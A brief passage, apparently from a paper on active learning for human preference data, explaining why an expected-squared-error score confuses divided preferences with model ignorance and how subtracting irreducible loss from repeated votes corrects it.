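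The score $s$ also fails to separate disagreement from neglect, because it includes irreducible loss. If a person chooses response 1 with probability 0.5 and the model correctly guesses 50%, the expected squared error is 0.25. If the probability is 0.9 and the model guesses 70%, the error is 0.13. The method would request a label in the first case, although only the second guess is wrong. This hardly matters for individuals with firm preferences, since their irreducible loss is near zero and an uncertain guess does reflect missing knowledge. But if the score were applied to whole groups, the method would direct labels to the most divided group. A developer can reduce the problem by estimating the irreducible squared loss from repeated votes and subtracting it from the average score.

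When a group's excess loss is already near zero, more votes on the same comparisons add little. A second choice from the same person, a rating of each response, or a question about what the person wants would help more, because it can show whether the group is divided and which members want what. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose, which is even easier to collect, can indicate how strongly they prefer one response.
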